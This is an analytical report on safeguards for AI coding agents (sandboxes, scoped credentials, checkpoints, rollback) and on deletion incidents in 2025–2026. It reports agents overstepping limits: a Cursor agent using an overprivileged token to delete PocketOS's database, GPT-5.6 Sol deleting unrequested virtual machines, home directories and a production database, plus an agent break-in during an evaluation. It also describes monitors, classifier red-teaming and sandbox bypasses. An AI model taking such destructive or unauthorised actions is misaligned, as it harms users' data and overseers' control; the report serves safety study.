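A sandbox limits which files and sites a command can reach, but it doesn't block harmful actions within those limits. Suppose the web shop's developer lets the agent contact a cloud provider to upload a new version, using a password that also allows deleting the database. Claude Code's proxy checks the site's name but by default doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted traffic, so it can't reliably distinguish an upload from a deletion. The cloud provider would accept either request because the password is valid for both.

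The agent may have more credentials than the developer realizes. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to block, so users have to name the files and settings they want to hide. For some credentials, Claude Code can instead give the command a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real value only on requests to sites the user has chosen. This keeps the credential secret, but a request to delete something on those sites would still succeed.

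Limiting what an agent's credentials allow is a better remedy for accidental deletion. Anthropic points out that a company can give an agent read-only access to a database far more widely than write access to live data. In Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code, the real Git credentials stay outside the sandbox, and a proxy checks each request, for example to ensure that the agent pushes only to the intended branch. Codex cloud makes the user's secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. This is safer still, but it rules out any task where the agent itself needs to log in.

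### Why users switch the sandbox off

On a Mac, Claude Code's sandbox needs no installation, and the user just runs `/sandbox` and chooses a mode. Linux users may first have to install two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu may also require a change to a system security profile. Gemini CLI's container option requires Docker or a similar program. These extra steps are not hard for an experienced programmer, but they are an obstacle for the newcomers who most need protection.

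An incomplete setup can also give false confidence. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start because something is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. The version that Anthropic documented in May 2026 showed a warning when this happened. Users can set Claude Code to refuse to start instead.

Once the sandbox is running, it interferes with a good deal of ordinary work. The problems and fixes below come from Anthropic's documentation.

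| Task | What happens in Claude Code's sandbox | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Running Docker | It doesn't work | Run selected Docker commands outside the sandbox |
| Connecting to a database | Most database programs can't connect | Run the script that needs the database outside |
| Pushing to Git over SSH, a secure connection, on a Mac | It fails even if the user has approved the site | Switch to HTTPS or run Git's network commands outside |
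| Testing against a server on the same computer | The command can't reach it by default | Change a setting on a Mac; run the command outside on Linux |
| Using GitHub's or Google Cloud's command-line tool on a Mac | Security checks on the connection may fail | Run the tool outside |

Most of these fixes run a command outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. The tools that need exceptions are often the ones that can do the most damage beyond the project folder. If a developer exempts the database script and the cloud tool, the sandbox still protects against a stray `rm -rf ~`, but it no longer covers the commands most likely to touch live data. Anthropic recommends narrow exceptions, such as exempting a single Docker command instead of all of them.

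Google's sandbox for Antigravity has had similar trouble. A user on the company's developer forum reported in *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)* that the sandbox blocked every file on the project's ignore list, which tells Git what to leave out of the saved history. The user assumed this was meant to protect passwords. But programmers also put the libraries their code depends on in that list, so the agent couldn't run the project's own Python. DeepakNess at first welcomed the sandbox as a safe way to let the agent act freely, then found it "annoying as hell" because it kept asking for a command to be run in the terminal.

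The code editor Zed has a sandbox for its own agent. Its developers say they tried to balance security and convenience because "a disabled sandbox is not a very effective sandbox." A slightly looser sandbox that people leave on may well prevent more damage than a strict one they turn off.

Vendors try to avoid this choice by granting extra access to one command at a time. Gemini CLI shows the user which extra folders or network access a command needs and grants them for that run only. Codex asks the user, or its automated reviewer, before a command leaves the sandbox. Frequent requests, though, bring back the approval fatigue that the sandbox was supposed to relieve. OpenAI advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox's boundary first, for instance by making another folder writable.

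Removing the boundary altogether is quicker. The Codex app offers full access in a menu next to the message box, alongside the default permissions. Full access removes all of Codex's default file limits. Some users learned this in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 deleted their files.

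## Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint can restore a user's files even if the user has turned off the sandbox and every approval prompt, as long as it contains the right data from before the mistake. Replit, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex save different things at different moments, and the differences matter most when an agent deletes something with a shell command.

### One mistake in four products

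Suppose the web shop's developer sends the agent one request and the agent takes three bad steps. It rewrites `checkout.py` with its editing tool, runs `rm -rf uploads`, and then deletes the orders table and all its records from a remote database. The developer notices an hour later.

| | The edited file | The deleted folder | The dropped table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes | Yes, if a checkpoint includes it | In the development database, if the user selects that option; not in an outside database |
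| Claude Code | Yes | No, apart from files the agent had already edited | No |
| Gemini CLI with checkpointing on | Yes | Yes, if the snapshot includes it | No |
| Gemini CLI with `/rewind` only | Yes | No | No |
| Codex | Through Git | Only if Git has a copy | No |

Replit can undo the most. Its agent automatically creates checkpoints at what it calls important milestones, each a Git commit, or saved version of the project. Rolling back also restores the project's packages and settings. Users can preview an old version before rolling back, according to Neon, which supplies Replit's database technology. Neon connects the preview to a separate branch of the database, and Replit loads the code and the agent's memory from the same moment.

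Neon describes a rollback as restoring code and data together. But according to Replit's current documentation, a rollback doesn't restore the development database unless the user selects "Database" under the additional options. A developer who accepted the defaults would get `checkout.py` and `uploads` back, but not the orders. This default does protect people who only want to undo a bad design change and keep their test records.

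Replit's agent can't change the production database, but a person or the published app could still drop a table there. Replit offers a point-in-time restore that returns the database to a chosen moment in the past 7 days on the Core plan, or 28 days on Pro and Teams. The restore would presumably also remove any data added after that moment, such as new orders, unless someone copied it out first.

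Claude Code creates a checkpoint before each of the user's prompts. Typing `/rewind`, or pressing Escape twice, opens a list of those prompts, from which the user can restore the code, the conversation or both. Anthropic keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

For these checkpoints, Claude Code backs up a file only when its editing tools are about to change it, so it would have the old `checkout.py` but none of the photographs. If the agent had edited a file earlier in the session and then deleted it with `rm`, Anthropic's developer documentation suggests that rewinding would bring that file back. Rewinding usually doesn't undo edits by subagents, helpers that handle parts of a task for the main agent. If deleting `uploads` had been the agent's only change, the menu wouldn't offer to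 restore code.

Gemini CLI can save a snapshot of the whole project. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, the harness does this when the user approves a tool that modifies files, such as the editing tool, and stores the snapshot in a separate Git repository in the home directory. The rewrite of `checkout.py` would therefore trigger a snapshot while `uploads` still existed, and the `/restore` command could bring back both the folder and the earlier version of the file. The command would also propose the original edit again, so the developer could accept it and keep the folder.

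This works only because the edit came first. Google mentions only file-editing tools as triggers, so a shell deletion presumably doesn't cause a snapshot of its own. Checkpointing is also off unless users turn it on in a settings file. Google's *Rewind* describes a separate command that undoes changes made by the agent's editing tools but not by shell commands. Anuraag Gupta's agent moved his files with shell commands in July 2025, so checkpointing would have let him recover them only if an earlier edit had triggered a snapshot of the same folder.

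### Codex's missing undo command

In November 2025, OpenAI's Codex documentation listed `/undo` as a way to revert the most recent turn, including an unwanted command. OpenAI later disabled it in a code change called *chore: un-ship undo*. Daniel Vaughan's *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (2026) explains that `/undo` had caused more problems than it solved. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* listed commands for viewing changes and copying the conversation, but none for restoring files.

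OpenAI advises users to make Git checkpoints before and after each task, but some users would rather have the `/undo` command back. In */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*, a forum thread from summer 2026, a user reports that OpenAI's Eric Traut answered this request by saying that people commit their work with Git or ask Codex to undo its changes. Asking Codex may well work for `checkout.py`, because the file's old text is probably still in the conversation, but it can't restore a photograph that exists nowhere else.

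The Codex desktop app has a review pane, described in OpenAI's *Review*, that lets the user revert all changes, one file or a single block of lines. It works only in a Git repository. The pane shows the user's own uncommitted changes alongside the agent's, so clicking "Revert all" could discard the user's work too.

The app can also have the agent work in a *worktree*, a second copy of the project's files that shares the same Git history. Deleting files there would not affect the original folder. According to OpenAI's *Worktrees*, Codex saves a snapshot before cleaning up an old worktree. Working in a worktree is the strongest protection Codex offers for the project, but the user has to choose it when starting a conversation.

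A Git commit may not include the files in `uploads`. Programmers often put folders of uploaded files on the project's ignore list, and an ordinary commit leaves out everything on that list. A developer could commit before every task, as OpenAI advises, and still have no copy of the photographs. Replit's checkpoints and Gemini CLI's snapshots also use Git, so they may leave out the same files.

### Snapshots that include shell commands

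Vendors can make checkpoints cover shell commands. Cline, another coding agent, saves a snapshot of the project after every tool call, including shell commands. Rewinding in GitHub's Copilot CLI also undoes changes that shell commands made to the workspace, but it undoes the user's own edits since the snapshot too, and deletes any files created since then.

If programmers keep typing while the agent works, such a rewind can also erase their edits, the same kind of work that OpenAI trains its models to leave alone. Claude Code's narrower checkpoints mostly avoid this problem, but `uploads` is lost. A snapshot of everything that let the user choose which files to restore would be better than either. Vaughan recommends DiffBack, a community tool for Codex that saves the files before the agent starts and afterwards lets the user accept or reject the changes to each one.

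### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its production database at Railway, a cloud hosting company. A coding agent deleted that database on April 24, 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was trying to fix mismatched credentials when it found a token, a password for programs, stored on disk. The token allowed far more than the task required, and the agent used it to tell Railway to delete a *volume*, the virtual disk that held the database. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the same request deleted them too. The agent later wrote that it had "guessed instead of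 verifying."

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a timeline the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He reported that the newest backup kept elsewhere was three months old and that Railway still hadn't recovered anything 30 hours after the deletion. Meanwhile, PocketOS's staff rebuilt bookings from payment receipts and email logs, according to Particle.news' *PocketOS Data Restored After AI Agent Wipe*.

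Railway recovered the data within days, using off-site disaster backups according to Particle.news. Crane evidently couldn't use these directly, and Railway's first replies had suggested that neither the database nor any backup was recoverable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. PocketOS was fortunate that the host had kept a copy that the token couldn't access.

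Railway had already solved much of this problem for people. In an earlier post on the company's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab described a 48-hour grace period during which customers could undo the deletion of a project or volume. The grace period applied to deletions made in the dashboard, but deletions made through Railway's API, the interface that other programs use, took effect at once. Abdelwahab wrote after the incident that agents tend to work through the API.

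Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions. It also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups when the volume itself is deleted, according to daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a summary of Abdelwahab's post. The company was still working on an easier way to limit what a token allows. For agents, it offered a connection that uses short-lived tokens, which should leave fewer powerful passwords stored on disk.

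Railway controls neither the model nor the harness, but it could make this fix without help from Anthropic or Cursor. Tom's Hardware noted that neither company had announced anything comparable. The delay protects Railway's customers from their own mistakes and from every agent, including those in full-access mode. It also doesn't depend on anyone recognizing a bad command in time. Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, which seems fair for the size of the loss, though the agent still should not have deleted anything.

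### What the 48-hour delay leaves out

The delay helps only if somebody notices in time. A deletion on Friday evening could be permanent by Monday morning.

It also covers only the deletion of a whole project or volume. Dropping a table, the third step in the web shop example, is an ordinary database command that leaves the volume in place, so the grace period never starts. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the Railway customer docrocket-mad lost bookings, customer records and financial data to such a command. When the customer asked about internal snapshots, the accepted answer was that the situation was very different from PocketOS's.

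In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, another customer, denseflux, describes asking an agent to set up a second program alongside a live app. The agent connected the program to the app's production database and overwrote the data. The customer's plan didn't include backups, and Railway's support bot replied, "We don't offer data restoration for user-initiated actions like this."

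Scheduled backups would have helped both customers. Railway's *Backups* describes daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 and monthly copies for 89. But customers have to turn them on for each service, as someone replying to muckenhammer-create (2026) pointed out in *Production Data Loss*. Even with daily backups, a restaurant or a rental company could lose most of a day's bookings.

### No friction beforehand

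Unlike an approval prompt, a checkpoint takes up almost none of the user's attention until something goes wrong. Saving one uses some disk space and a little time, but the agent doesn't have to wait for the user to respond. This makes checkpoints attractive to vendors, whose customers want agents that keep working.

Cline's documentation says "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero" and suggests that users no longer need to review every change carefully before approving it, because they can let the agent move fast and roll back.

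That is close to true for edits to source code, but too optimistic as general advice. In the original expected-loss example, the loss would double if users stopped reviewing commands because they trusted rollback. Rollback would then have to recover 90% of the damage instead of 80% to keep the loss the same.

Some damage can't be undone. If an agent publishes customers' addresses, restoring the database doesn't make them private again. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a rollback also run *compensation actions*, which reverse each outside effect where possible. For example, a shop can refund a mistaken charge, but it can only apologize for a mistaken email.

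Rollback can also cause new problems, because it may erase the agent's record of what it has done. Suppose the web shop's agent refunds an order, then breaks a file, and the developer restores both the files and the conversation to a point before the refund. The agent's prompt no longer shows the refund, so the agent may issue it again. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested rollbacks in five agent frameworks and found that failures caused by this mismatch between restored state and outside effects recurred across different designs.

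Recovering data also doesn't undo the effects of downtime. PocketOS got its records back, but its customers had already spent days renting out cars without some of their recent reservations.

The checkpoint features also do little to protect the rest of the user's computer. Replit's projects are stored on Replit's servers, but the other three agents can run on a machine with personal files that no checkpoint includes. Gemini CLI keeps its snapshots in the home directory, so `rm -rf ~` could delete the project and its checkpoints together, much as PocketOS lost its database and backups in one request. A user who gives Codex full access would be no better off, since few people keep their whole home directory in Git.

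## The GPT-5.6 deletions of July 2026

Several people who gave GPT-5.6 full access to their computers in July 2026 lost files this way. OpenAI makes both the model and the harness, so it could fix either. By late August it had reportedly changed both. OpenAI had published a warning about the model two weeks before its general release.

### The June warning

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26 and released it generally on July 9. The flagship version is called Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reported that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did.

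This finding came from a simulation of OpenAI's own coding work. Researchers took the opening parts of real staff sessions and had GPT-5.5 and Sol each continue from the same point. Another model simulated the results of their commands, so nothing real could break. The simulation was fairly convincing. When Sol had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

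An automated monitor then graded each continuation from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behavior that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to," such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI hadn't observed Sol taking any.

In simulation, Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real staff sessions. OpenAI plotted the simulated rates in a chart but described them in the text only as low. In a later simulation, reported in OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra, Sol had 73 flagged runs, or about one in 740 tasks. At that rate, a programmer who gave Sol ten similar tasks a day would see one flagged action about every 74 working days, though it might not be a deletion.

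In one case from the June card, a user authorized Sol to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped programs running on them and forcibly removed worktrees. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected. OpenAI doesn't give the case a severity level, but it seems to fit level 3.

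OpenAI suspected that the increase came partly from Sol's persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI's staff use heavily. Customers who used lower settings may therefore have run less risk than the staff did. Instructions that emphasized persistence could make the problem worse.

OpenAI said that reducing this behavior was a major focus of research for future models. For the current model, it advised users to supervise the agent's work, especially over long sessions. That advice was sensible, but many people use full-access mode because they don't want to supervise the agent. OpenAI repeated the findings, the virtual machine case and the advice in the card for the July 9 release.

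### A Mac and a production database

The first reports came within days. Matt Shumer, an investor and chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI, wrote on X that Sol had "just accidentally deleted almost all" of his Mac's files, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. He had given it a cleanup task. A few days later, software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that Sol had deleted his entire production database. Another developer, Joey Kudish, said it had deleted files it shouldn't have touched.

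The OECD's incident monitor classes the deletions as an AI incident in an entry dated July 12, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). An AI wrote the entry from press coverage, so it isn't independent confirmation.

On July 16, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports." He wrote that the deletions most commonly happened when users had full-access mode on, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review to stop a bad command. The model then tried to change a setting called `$HOME` and deleted the user's home directory by mistake.

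Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode without a sandbox. That may be true, but OpenAI, which had investigated the reports, said only that the deletions "most commonly" happened under those conditions.

### How a temporary folder became the home directory

`$HOME` is an *environment variable*, a named value that programs can look up. It normally holds the path of the user's home directory, where many programs keep their settings. To test a program without touching those settings, a programmer can point `$HOME` at an empty temporary folder. This is a common technique, and nothing is wrong with a model using it.

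Sottiaux didn't explain in the statement why the change to `$HOME` failed to protect the real directory. The steps below show one way this could happen, again using the web shop as the example.

1. The model creates an empty folder called `/tmp/shop-test`.
2. It runs the shop's tests with `HOME=/tmp/shop-test npm test`. A value written in front of a command like this applies only to that command.
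3. The tests finish, and `$HOME` refers to the real home directory again.
4. The model wants to remove the temporary folder and proposes `rm -rf "$HOME"`, as though the change were still in effect.
5. The shell replaces `$HOME` with the path of the real home directory, and `rm` deletes it.

The same thing can happen if the model changes `$HOME` in one tool call and deletes the folder in the next, because a harness may start a fresh shell for each call. The new shell doesn't inherit the change, even though the change is still in the model's prompt.

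A different variable name would have made the mistake far less dangerous. If the model had called its folder `$TEST_HOME` and the shell had lost the value, `rm -rf "$TEST_HOME"` would have deleted nothing. But a different name doesn't make every command safe, because with the value missing, `rm -rf "$TEST_HOME"/*` becomes `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete everything on the disk.

Codex's default sandbox would have protected everything in the home directory outside the project. Auto-review, if enabled, would have checked any request to run the command outside the sandbox.

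The Decoder connected the deletions to the system card, in which OpenAI had described a model that takes destructive actions without asking, but the connection is loose. With the virtual machines, Sol had identified the names as different and went ahead anyway. In the `$HOME` error, it was apparently trying to delete a folder it had created and got the path wrong. A model could become much better at respecting a user's limits and still make the path error.

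### Lemos's database

Lemos's loss had a different cause. According to Vaughan, Sol ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked. Integration tests check that the parts of a system work together, and they often fill a database with sample records and then clear it. This is harmless in a database set aside for testing, but in the production database it deletes customers' records.

This looks more like the overreach OpenAI had reported in June, since nobody had asked for the tests. It also calls for different fixes, because a check that stops `rm` from deleting the home directory would not have helped. The tests would presumably have cleared the records with database commands. Codex's default sandbox turns off network access, so it would probably have blocked the connection if the database was on another computer. A separate database for testing would have protected the records even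 in full-access mode.

### From the July promises to the August post-mortem

In the July statement, Sottiaux promised a new developer message, more guidance toward safer permission settings and additional safeguards. Techzine reports that he considered the deletions unacceptable even for users who had deliberately turned the protections off. The Decoder calls the first change an update to OpenAI's "developer docs," probably a misreading of "developer message."

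The new message, added a week after the general release, partly reversed OpenAI's decision to drop the extra cautious prompting for GPT-5.6. But the earlier prompting concerned conflicts with a user's edits, so there is little reason to think that keeping it would have prevented the `$HOME` error.

None of the July promises involved retraining. Retraining came with the post-mortem, which Sottiaux had promised within days and OpenAI published in August. According to 0dev's *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, the model had reused system variables such as `$HOME` for temporary cleanup. OpenAI responded by instructing the model not to reuse them, strengthening checks on risky deletions and adding reinforcement learning. It also reportedly made full-access mode harder to enter by accident. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent*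 (2026), a summary of The Decoder's coverage, adds that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it.

| Fix | Type | First reported |
|---|---|---|
| New developer message | Written instruction | July 16 |
| Guidance toward safer permission settings | Permission mode | July 16 |
| Additional safeguards, not specified | Harness | July 16 |
| Instruction not to reuse system variables | Written instruction | August |
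| Check on what a deletion command will delete | Harness | By August 20 |
| Block on entering full-access mode by accident | Permission mode | August |
| Added reinforcement learning | Retraining | August |

The August fixes may overlap with the July ones. For instance, the instruction about system variables may be part of the new developer message, and the deletion check may be one of the unspecified safeguards.

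The deletion check addresses the `$HOME` error most directly. The shell expands `$HOME` to a path before running the command, so a harness can check that path and block the command if it is the home directory. This doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, but it could miss a Python script that removes the same folder.

The block on accidental full access wouldn't help users who turn on full access deliberately to get around the sandbox. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post about an earlier model on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing about 240 GB after switching to full access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. Guidance toward safer settings may not persuade such users unless the sandbox also becomes easier to work in.

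Reinforcement learning could help with more kinds of mistakes, including Lemos's, if the training covered them. But if OpenAI applied this training only to later models, people who stayed on GPT-5.6 got only the changes to its instructions and harness.

### A ban that deleted a home directory

On August 4, before the post-mortem coverage, Codex deleted another home directory, this time on Windows. The command that deleted it came from OpenAI's safety instructions. In *Data as Code*, Vaughan (2026) reconstructs the case from a bug report.

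1. The user asked Codex to review files from past sessions. Each file began with a copy of the instructions OpenAI gives the model, including a ban on running `rm -rf $HOME`.
2. Codex put the name of one of these files where Bash, a common shell, expects a program. Bash therefore tried to run the file instead of just reading it.
3. The instructions had backticks around the forbidden command. Programmers use these marks to show that a piece of text is code, but Bash treats text between backticks as a command to run.
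4. Bash ran the forbidden command and deleted the home directory. Codex had written its own command to discard error messages, so nothing showed that anything had gone wrong.

It isn't known whether the ban was part of OpenAI's response to the July deletions. If it was, a fix for one set of deletions caused another. Either way, the written ban did nothing to enforce the rule, but it gave Bash a command to execute. Vaughan suggests describing forbidden commands in ordinary words, which the model could still understand but a shell couldn't run.

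Codex version 0.147.0, which was current when Vaughan wrote on August 18, recognized more forms of forced `rm` command. Vaughan points out that this wouldn't have helped, because the command Codex proposed contained only the name of a session file. To catch this command before running it, a harness would have had to notice that the file wasn't a program.

Vaughan also argues that the mistake bypassed the sandbox. That is hard to reconcile with the timeline. Codex ran an ordinary Bash command, and a sandbox should also cover any process that command starts. The user may not have had a sandbox turned on.

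In another Windows report from August, 417 session transcripts disappeared from Codex's own folder while its desktop app was running. The app logged no error, and the user received no warning for about four hours. The cause may have been an ordinary software bug rather than a bad decision by the model, but the loss would still be a problem for anyone who needed the transcripts to investigate a deletion.

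### Later models and a complaint in November

OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, and OpenAI's simulations of staff tasks and workplace software support this.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the largest difference, on a test the company built after the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR, an independent evaluator, OpenAI agents carried out that break-in during a cybersecurity evaluation. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Sol ran without the safeguards in the released product, so its 48% reflects the model more than the harness. But Astra is a new generation of model, and OpenAI had more than one reason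 to train it differently after July.

None of these tests measures the `$HOME` error on its own. The Astra card also has no separate section for the overwriting test that OpenAI had reported since November 2025, so it adds no new score for that test.

Later in September, OpenAI released a new Sol. According to *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the company trained it with methods similar to Astra's, including those for alignment. OpenAI's October 7 update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes tests of whether the models respect Auto-review and warnings. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covering the next versions of Astra and Sol, followed on November 17.

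Complaints continued in November, when lasertiger reported a failure with GPT-6 Sol and Codex version 0.166.0 in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*. The user says that Codex, asked only to reboot a server, damaged systemd, the program that starts and manages most other services on many Linux machines. It also allegedly destroyed containers and ran unrelated scripts, at a cost of more than $10,000.

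This is one person's account, so we can't tell from it whether such failures have become more or less common. If it is accurate, the failure resembles the virtual machine case more than the `$HOME` error, because the agent did far more than the user requested. A check that protects the home directory probably wouldn't have prevented it.

### Why the fixes can't be credited separately

OpenAI hasn't published a monthly count of deletions, and monthly totals alone couldn't show how much the new instructions, the deletion check and the retraining each helped. Suppose users reported 80 deletions in July and 10 in September. Each of the three changes might have halved the number, or the deletion check might have prevented seven-eighths of the deletions while the other two changes did nothing.

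After the news in July, some users probably also turned the sandbox back on or made backups without prompting from OpenAI. Astra's system card came out on September 3, only two weeks after Renascence described the deletion check. That left little time to observe GPT-5.6 with all the fixes in place before people started moving to newer models.

OpenAI could separate the effects by giving each fix to a random half of users, but deletions are so rare that the test would need many sessions. To reliably detect that a fix halved the deletion rate, OpenAI would need roughly 50 deletions in the group without the fix and 25 in the group with it. If one session in 100,000 ended in a deletion without the fix (also an invented rate), each group would need about five million sessions. OpenAI would also be knowingly withholding each fix from half of its users.

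A simulation would be cheaper and wouldn't endanger anyone's files. OpenAI could run many cleanup tasks that involve a temporary `$HOME` under all eight combinations of old or new weights, old or new instructions, and deletion check on or off. Its workplace test already covered part of this design by comparing two models with and without a written confirmation policy.

Even then, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose the old product would delete 100 home directories, and the deletion check and the retraining would each independently prevent 90% of those deletions. Either fix alone would leave 10 deletions, and both together would leave one. The retraining prevents 90 deletions if it is counted first, but only nine if it is counted after the check, which has already prevented 90. In both cases, it prevents 90% of the deletions that remain.

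The kinds of deletion that remain can still provide some evidence. The check should reduce losses of home directories and have almost no effect on databases. If database losses like Lemos's also became rarer, the model or users' settings would be a more likely explanation than the check. OpenAI could also count how often the check blocks an attempt to delete a home directory, since each block is a mistake the model made despite the new instructions and any retraining.

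## Which fixes commercial incentives favored

Within days of the July 2026 deletions, OpenAI promised new instructions and safeguards, but word of retraining came only in August. A year earlier, Replit had announced no retraining. Commercial incentives could explain these choices. A harness change usually ships faster than a new model, and a company that rents its model can't retrain it. Vendors may also prefer fixes that let agents work longer without interruption, since uninterrupted work is much of what they sell. And if a safeguard is optional, the vendor can blame a loss on the user who turned it off.

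Vendors have openly given two of these reasons. OpenAI listed quick updates as the first benefit of moving its confirmation policy from the weights to the instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they built automated reviewers partly to interrupt users less. No vendor discussed here has said it chose a fix because it couldn't retrain or wanted to shift blame, so the case for those two explanations rests on what the companies did.

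### Speed

If companies chose fixes for speed, even those that own their models would change the harness first and retrain later. OpenAI did this in 2026, and it promised the same order for a smaller problem in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*. Replit made its first harness fixes within days.

A vendor can also improve an automated reviewer quickly. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic ran a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across old and new attacks,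 the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo's attacks were malicious by design, so these rates don't carry over to accidental deletions.

But harness changes aren't always fast. Replit took seven weeks to add a planning-only mode and almost 11 months to eliminate its last shared databases. A vendor can add an instruction or give new apps a second database in days, but moving existing customers' data takes much longer. At the pace OpenAI was releasing models, a retrained model could have arrived sooner than some harness fixes.

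OpenAI was already training models against destructive actions in November 2025, eight months before the GPT-5.6 deletions, so speed can't explain that choice either. The training used a simulated user who edits the model's files, which a company would have had little reason to build if it only wanted a quick answer to bad publicity.

### Who owned the model

The agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database ran on Anthropic's models. Replit announced on May 23, 2025 that its agent had moved to Claude Sonnet 4. According to The Stack, Lemkin used both Sonnet 4 and the larger Claude Opus 4. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that he had apparently switched to Sonnet 4 by the time of the deletion because of cost and performance. Sonnet 4 therefore probably proposed the deletion, and Replit couldn't change the model's weights.

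A year later, Replit was still renting its main models. In April 2026, it moved its agent's Power mode to Claude Opus 4.7. In August, it made a new Free Mode the default for subscribers, and that mode runs only on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Replit taps OpenAI’s low-cost Luna model for new ‘Free Mode’*. OpenAI says Replit can send harder tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, Replit's *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026) described a system that picks a model for each task by quality, speed and cost.

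A company that rents its model still has some influence over how the model behaves. Replit found that fixed instructions didn't work well enough for long tasks, according to ZenML's *Decision-Time Guidance for Long-Trajectory Agentic Coding Systems*. Replit's harness now inserts guidance during the task, based on what the agent is doing.

Some suppliers also let customers *fine-tune* a model by training it further on their own examples. Replit tried this for difficult tasks such as editing files. According to an older ZenML case study, the experiments produced no breakthrough, and the big improvement came from switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a company in Replit's position, adopting a supplier's next model may well be a better investment than fine-tuning one.

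Renting several models also strengthens the case for harness fixes. If Replit had somehow retrained Sonnet 4, the work would have been wasted once customers' tasks went to Luna or Sol. A separate production database protects live records whichever model the agent uses.

Cursor chose to train its own model, Composer 2, starting from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor first trained the model on more code and then used reinforcement learning in a close imitation of the real Cursor environment. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 the same way, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

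Training inside a copy of the harness could help with mistakes like the `$HOME` error, where a model may have misjudged whether a setting carried over from one command to the next. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that Cursor promoted Composer 2.5 partly on following complex instructions more reliably. That aim is broader than avoiding deletions, but Cursor could train for both.

Retraining Composer, Cursor's own model, protects only the customers who use it, though. Cursor also offers other companies' models, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so retraining Composer could not have prevented that deletion. Cursor also can't count on keeping the other models. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to stop supplying its models directly to Cursor on November 12, after SpaceX bought Cursor. Any safeguard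 in Cursor's harness would remain in place after such a change.

The table compares four vendors' first public responses. If ownership decided the type of fix, the two that could retrain should stand out.

| Vendor | Model that failed | Could the vendor retrain it? | First fixes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Probably Claude Sonnet 4 | No | Separate databases, better restore, a planning-only mode |
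| Anthropic, late 2025 | Claude | Yes | Prompt for catastrophic removals, with no stated link to the deletions |
| Cursor, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No | None |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Yes | New instructions, safer settings, other safeguards |

Whether a vendor owns its model explains why Replit never announced any retraining and why OpenAI eventually could, but not why vendors that own their models also started by tightening the harness.

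### Longer runs without interruption

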